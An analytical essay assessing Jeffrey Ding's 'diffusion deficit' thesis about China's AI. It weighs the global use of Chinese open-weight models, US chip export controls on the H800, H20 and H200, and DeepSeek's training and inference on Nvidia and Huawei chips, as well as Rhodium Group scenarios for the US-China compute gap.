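Chinese open-weight models have succeeded abroad. By mid-2025, users of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, had downloaded more models from China than from any other country, according to The Wire China. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) called Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" and noted their growing use in the United States. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, has offered subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and, before that, a version of R1 it had retrained to remove censorship.

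Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy may sit idle while another serves thousands of people. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, counts the tokens those models process. In the week of 30 March to 5 April 2026, Chinese models processed 12.96 trillion of the service's 27 trillion tokens, or 48 percent. Asia Society's *China 5* reported this under a headline about nearly half of "the World's AI Traffic", but OpenRouter is one platform, and its total excludes direct use of ChatGPT and access that companies buy straight from OpenAI or Anthropic.

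Little of this is diffusion in Ding's sense, because when an American start-up builds a product on Kimi, the United States gets most of the productivity gain. Ding had stressed how much countries benefit from foreign inventions, citing an estimate that high-income countries owe over 90 percent of their productivity improvements to knowledge from abroad. On that reasoning, free Chinese models could strengthen the American economy.

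China does gain when foreign developers learn to work with its models and its laboratories win influence and perhaps customers. But the model's maker may earn nothing when someone else runs it. The computing often happens on other companies' machines. In the second quarter of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 63 percent of the world cloud market and Chinese providers 8 percent, according to Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*. Ding also said his argument did not cover some kinds of power well, including prestige and control over supply chains. Popularity abroad is therefore better evidence about the quality and price of Chinese models than about the diffusion deficit.

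### Objections to the diffusion thesis

Open weights might remove the bottleneck Ding describes. The Chinese journal *Beijing Cultural Review* argued in an editorial that DeepSeek had quickly entered education, healthcare and manufacturing because organisations could run it cheaply on their own premises. In *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, Lu analysed the editorial for ChinAI, where Ding called some of its comparisons "overly crude".

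The editorial makes a fair point about cost and trust. A firm that won't send its data to a cloud provider can run an open model itself, so low cloud adoption is a worse guide to AI adoption than it used to be. But the firm still needs people who can connect the model to its records and check the results. The same difficulty arose with the all-in-one machines. If anything, open weights make these skills matter more, because everyone can get the same model.

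A second objection is that the Chinese state can push technology into factories faster than a market would. Harvard D3 describes a "cascading" system, in which local governments quickly turn national targets into orders of their own. Liuzhou's city government, for instance, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its robots into local car supply chains. IDC's figures for industrial firms fit this account, and Counterpoint Research's *Measuring China's AI Diffusion Velocity Lead Over the US* (2026) puts China ahead in speed.

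Targets also reward officials for reporting adoption, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Ding thought this had happened with DeepSeek in early 2025. *China's Tech Power is Overrated*, an essay that relies on his idea of a diffusion deficit, adds that China's official figures on manufacturing and GDP have become less reliable. But state pressure does not rule out real adoption, and robots working on car production lines are harder to dismiss than unused servers. This objection is the most likely to prove Ding wrong about China, though it would not refute his theory.

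The third objection, if correct, would damage the theory itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to change the balance of power among nations, and that the United States has limited time to secure its lead. Anthropic expects a government that controls a new military capability to deploy it "in weeks, not years". If so, the country with the best model could pull far ahead before ordinary diffusion had begun.

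Ding replied that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies had spread slowly, and that electricity took decades to transform armed forces. He also cited an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising the system. Ding asked how long such a change would take across a whole economy.

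The experiment supports both sides. The engineers had to reorganise their work, but three people managed it and produced a working product. AI may be able to help a company reorganise around it, which electric motors could not do for factory owners. Ding conceded that AI might differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development, but he spent only a few sentences on this. One reader, who said the book had shaped their thinking, called this "an analytical mistake". The criticism is fair, because the historical record supports Ding only if AI spreads the way earlier technologies did.

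## What DeepSeek showed about chip export controls

DeepSeek came close to matching the best American models using about two thousand Nvidia chips. Within days of the market crash, some commentators argued that this showed American limits on selling chips to China were useless, and others that they were too loose. Ding had opposed the controls before DeepSeek released V3, but his reason was different. He thought their drawbacks would outlast their benefits.

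### The rules and the chips made to fit them

The first rules, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both, so Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers. The H800 ran AI calculations as fast as the H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, under the limit of 600. The slower connection was a handicap because large models train on many chips at once, but good engineers could work around it.

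Schneider and colleagues report that the US government changed the limits in October 2023 to block the H800. The new limits applied to computing power, both in total and relative to the chip's size, regardless of connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes much more slowly than the H100 but has fast memory.

For a year, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip nearly as good as the H100. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in that period exceeded $9 billion. Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pointed out to Congress that the gap in the controls took twelve months to close.

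DeepSeek's account of training V3 on 2,048 H800s fits this history. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence that the company had evaded the controls, and calculated that its methods could achieve the reported efficiency on those chips. This does not prove that DeepSeek complied, because it is hard to tell from a finished model what hardware trained it. Schneider and colleagues add that a company that had used H100s, which were never legal in China, would have had a reason to hide it.

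### Ding's argument

Ding (2024) called the American approach to the "chip war" unstrategic in *Sour or Sweet Grapes*, a September issue of ChinAI. He returned to the subject on 3 February 2025 in "A Rejoinder on DeepSeek and export controls", a response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. AI can help build better AI, so a temporary lead might become a lasting one. If the two countries had equally good AI, he thought China could put more talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead.

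Ding quoted and extended his reply in ChinAI in May 2026, when Anthropic again called for tighter controls. He also quoted an earlier critique he had made of the policy. Together they give an argument in four steps:

1. The deadline is doubtful. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has consistently heard that human-level AI was two years away.
2. Even very capable AI would take a decade or more to change national power, because general-purpose technologies spread slowly.
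3. Controls have costs that build up over time. They may speed up China's development of its own high-end chips, and they may lead companies to rearrange supply chains so that future controls no longer reach them.
4. If AI takes at least a decade to matter, those costs count for more and the benefits of the controls for less.

Ding therefore grants that the controls have benefits, and he could be right even if they hold Chinese laboratories back. He also disputed Amodei's military point, citing his forthcoming paper, which finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its military and industry. He added that tighter controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on AI safety, particularly if chips could carry equipment for verifying agreements, but conceded that the controls might still be worthwhile.

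The third step fits poorly with Ding's earlier doubts about Chinese chipmaking. If China is far from making its own advanced chips, there is less progress for controls to accelerate. Ding can answer that ten years is a long time in chipmaking, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives him some support. Western chips calculated about ten times as fast as Chinese ones in 2018, but only about three times as fast when Epoch AI compared Nvidia's B200 with Huawei's Ascend 910C. However, comparing the best chips doesn't show how many of them each side can make.

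### What one good model could prove

Several early defenders of the controls pointed to their timing. Heim and Huang argued in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that it was premature to call the controls ineffective because real restrictions began only in October 2023. A company that had stocked up on H800s by then could still train on them a year later. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rules were weak, but it shows very little about the rules that replaced them.

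*DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, argued that DeepSeek had benefited from gaps in the rules, including the sale of near-equivalent chips and smuggling, and that Washington should close them. RAND also pointed out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the chip embargo his company's main constraint. Liang had no reason to flatter American policy, though a chip shortage is also a convenient excuse for any company that is behind. Ball likewise thought, in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025), that R1 did not invalidate the controls.

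Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued the reverse, that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress because they force its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. V3 offers some support for this, since DeepSeek's engineers had the chips exchange data while they calculated, which made up for much of the H800's slow connection. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to far more chips. The chip shortage may have made Chinese engineers more inventive without helping China catch up.

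V3's low training cost also does not mean that chips have stopped mattering. Mok estimated that 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, part of DeepSeek's presumed holdings, would alone have cost close to $80 million, about fourteen times the reported cost of the V3 run. DeepSeek also struggled to follow R1. The National Interest's *Dynamic Precision Export Control* attributes the delay of R2, its planned successor, to American rules and short supply, made worse by Beijing's pressure to use Huawei chips. V4 came sixteen months after V3. One would expect such delays if the controls took effect slowly, but Beijing's role makes it hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused.

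### Serving a model to millions of people

DeepSeek's success made Chinese companies want more chips. ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, from March 2025, featured a Chinese report on a rush for H20s, which Chinese technology companies had once neglected. Tencent, which owns WeChat, had recently ordered 100,000 to 200,000 of them, roughly 50 to 100 times the number of chips DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

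The H20 suited this work because it had fast memory. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more for inference than calculating speed. The Chinese report put the H20's performance at a tenth of the H100's but judged it more than enough for inference. The 2023 rules had limited calculating speed, which training needs most, but left a good inference chip on sale.

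The report relied heavily on Yao Xin, who runs the Chinese cloud company PPIO and expected Nvidia's monopoly to weaken. Yao cited a test in which Huawei's Ascend 910C reached 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 at inference. Ding told readers to keep Yao's commercial interest in mind. He also warned that people making such comparisons often don't say whether the chip was running the full DeepSeek model or a distilled one, a smaller model trained on R1's answers.

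The difference between the distilled models and the full one is large. Ding's readers had learned this two weeks earlier from an issue titled "Can Chinese AI chips even run DeepSeek?". In an article Ding translated, *For some Chinese chips, "no end in sight"*, Bao (2025) reported that nearly 20 Chinese chip companies had quickly announced support for the distilled models, but only a few had managed to support the full one.

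Memory was one obstacle to running DeepSeek's full model on Chinese chips. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, which barely fits on a server with eight 96-gigabyte chips, or 768 gigabytes in total. Nvidia's H100 could work directly in FP8, the one-byte number format DeepSeek used, but Chinese chips could not. Storing each parameter in two bytes instead takes about 1,342 gigabytes, which requires at least two of these servers. Chinese companies had no good equivalent of Nvidia's technology for linking chips, so every extra server slowed the model down.

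Leading Chinese chip companies were getting 10 tokens per second from 16 or 32 chips. Their target was 25, about a quarter of the H100's performance, and Bao put comfortable reading speed at about 20. Someone at a Chinese computing centre said that one domestic chip, even after tuning, would reach only about 10 percent of the performance of Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip. A country can therefore have an excellent model without having good machines to run it on. Bao's sources spoke under pseudonyms and described a few weeks in early 2025, and some expected the problems to ease within months. Even so, their account is more convincing than Yao's single percentage because it explains where the time goes.

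Huawei has since made progress. According to AI Central (2026), its Ascend 950PR, which supports inference for V4, went into mass production in April 2026 with a target of 750,000 units by year-end. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba placed bulk orders, and prices rose by roughly 20 percent, a sign that demand still exceeded supply. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools, to equip its own factories and to copy.

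It is less clear whether DeepSeek can train a frontier model on Huawei's chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that Huawei's statement about its part in the training did not specify which stage used its chips. The later stages need much less computing than the first. In a leaked transcript, Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's current generation. Huawei's chips are a usable substitute at that ratio, but needing four to replace one of Nvidia's is a disadvantage for a company short of chips.

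In May 2026, Ding titled an issue of his newsletter "DeepSeek's 'Huawei-like' Mission in AI". Soon afterwards, he devoted another issue to CANN, the software programmers need to use Huawei's AI chips, and what it could do for China's "independent compute capacity".

### How the rules changed

The controls are also hard to judge because Washington kept changing them. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* traces how the Trump administration loosened them in 2025, when it began letting companies sell chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

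| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits; Nvidia designs the H800 to fit them |
| October 2023 | New limits block the H800; Nvidia designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | A licence requirement halts sales of the H20 |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD may resume sales if they pay the US Treasury 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Nvidia may sell the more capable H200, for 25 percent |
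| January 2026 | Officials review advanced chip exports case by case instead of presuming denial |
| November 2026 | Chinese companies' large-scale use of advanced US chips in overseas data centres requires a licence |

The last change may matter most, because Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which the earlier rules allowed. The new rule took effect on 19 November. It also adds licence requirements for five countries where the risk of smuggling is high, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and six other firms in the region.

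The effects appeared within days, at least in companies' plans. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters in November, but the rule could delay it into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the outlook as dire.

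These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and Z.AI has already released a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones. But the forecasts weaken any argument that Chinese success since 2022 shows that controls cannot work, because Moonshot would not expect such a delay if overseas chips made no difference.

The Z.AI case also counts against Ding's argument in May that Anthropic had made an "unfounded assumption" in claiming that Chinese laboratories depend on large-scale distillation of American models. He mostly responded by warning that Anthropic's broad language could harm American developers and by mocking the company's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. Neither point is relevant to whether the claim is true. One of the Business Times' sources said Z.AI's delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. One source on one company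 does not prove that the whole industry depends on distillation, but it is better evidence than Ding offered.

### A short race or a long one

Few people now argue that controls can stop China. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* held in 2025 that they could at best slow it, and the Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) observes that the debate has moved from whether controls work to "for how long". That moves the debate to Ding's framing, in which the value of a delay depends on what happens during it.

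Rhodium Group has estimated, under two scenarios, how much more computing power will be installed in the United States than will be available to Chinese firms. In one, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. In the other, the government enforces strict controls and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China struggles to expand chip production | 2030, if China succeeds |
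|---|---|---|---|
| Rent computing power to China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In each column, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. Ding's objection holds only if the controls themselves determine which column applies. Suppose China would struggle to make its own chips if it could rent American ones, but would succeed if cut off. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, and under strict controls the United States would have given up the Chinese market for no lasting gain. If Chinese production would be the same under either policy, the controls benefit the United States even in the long run.

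Rhodium's figures are not enough to show which is right. The experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) think the latest restrictions add to Beijing's incentive to develop its own chips. Brookings' *Ball game's over* says American chipmakers have already lost the Chinese market, and it warns against extending controls to third countries, a step Washington took in November. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and it has pressed Chinese companies to buy Huawei chips even when American ones were available. Controls probably speed up this effort but are not its main cause, so Ding's third step is true, but the effect is smaller than his argument needs.

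Amodei's case is strongest in the 2027 column. A twelvefold lead that year would be worth a great deal if AI began to improve itself then, and much less if AI's effects took decades to arrive. Ding mocked Anthropic for moving the date from 2026 to 2028, which is a little unfair, since Amodei had predicted 2026 or 2027 and Anthropic's paper describes what the world might look like the year after. Failed forecasts are a reason for caution about new ones, but they do not show that AI is still ten years from mattering. Rhodium Group judged in December 2026 that AI could not yet build its successors without human help but might soon be able to.
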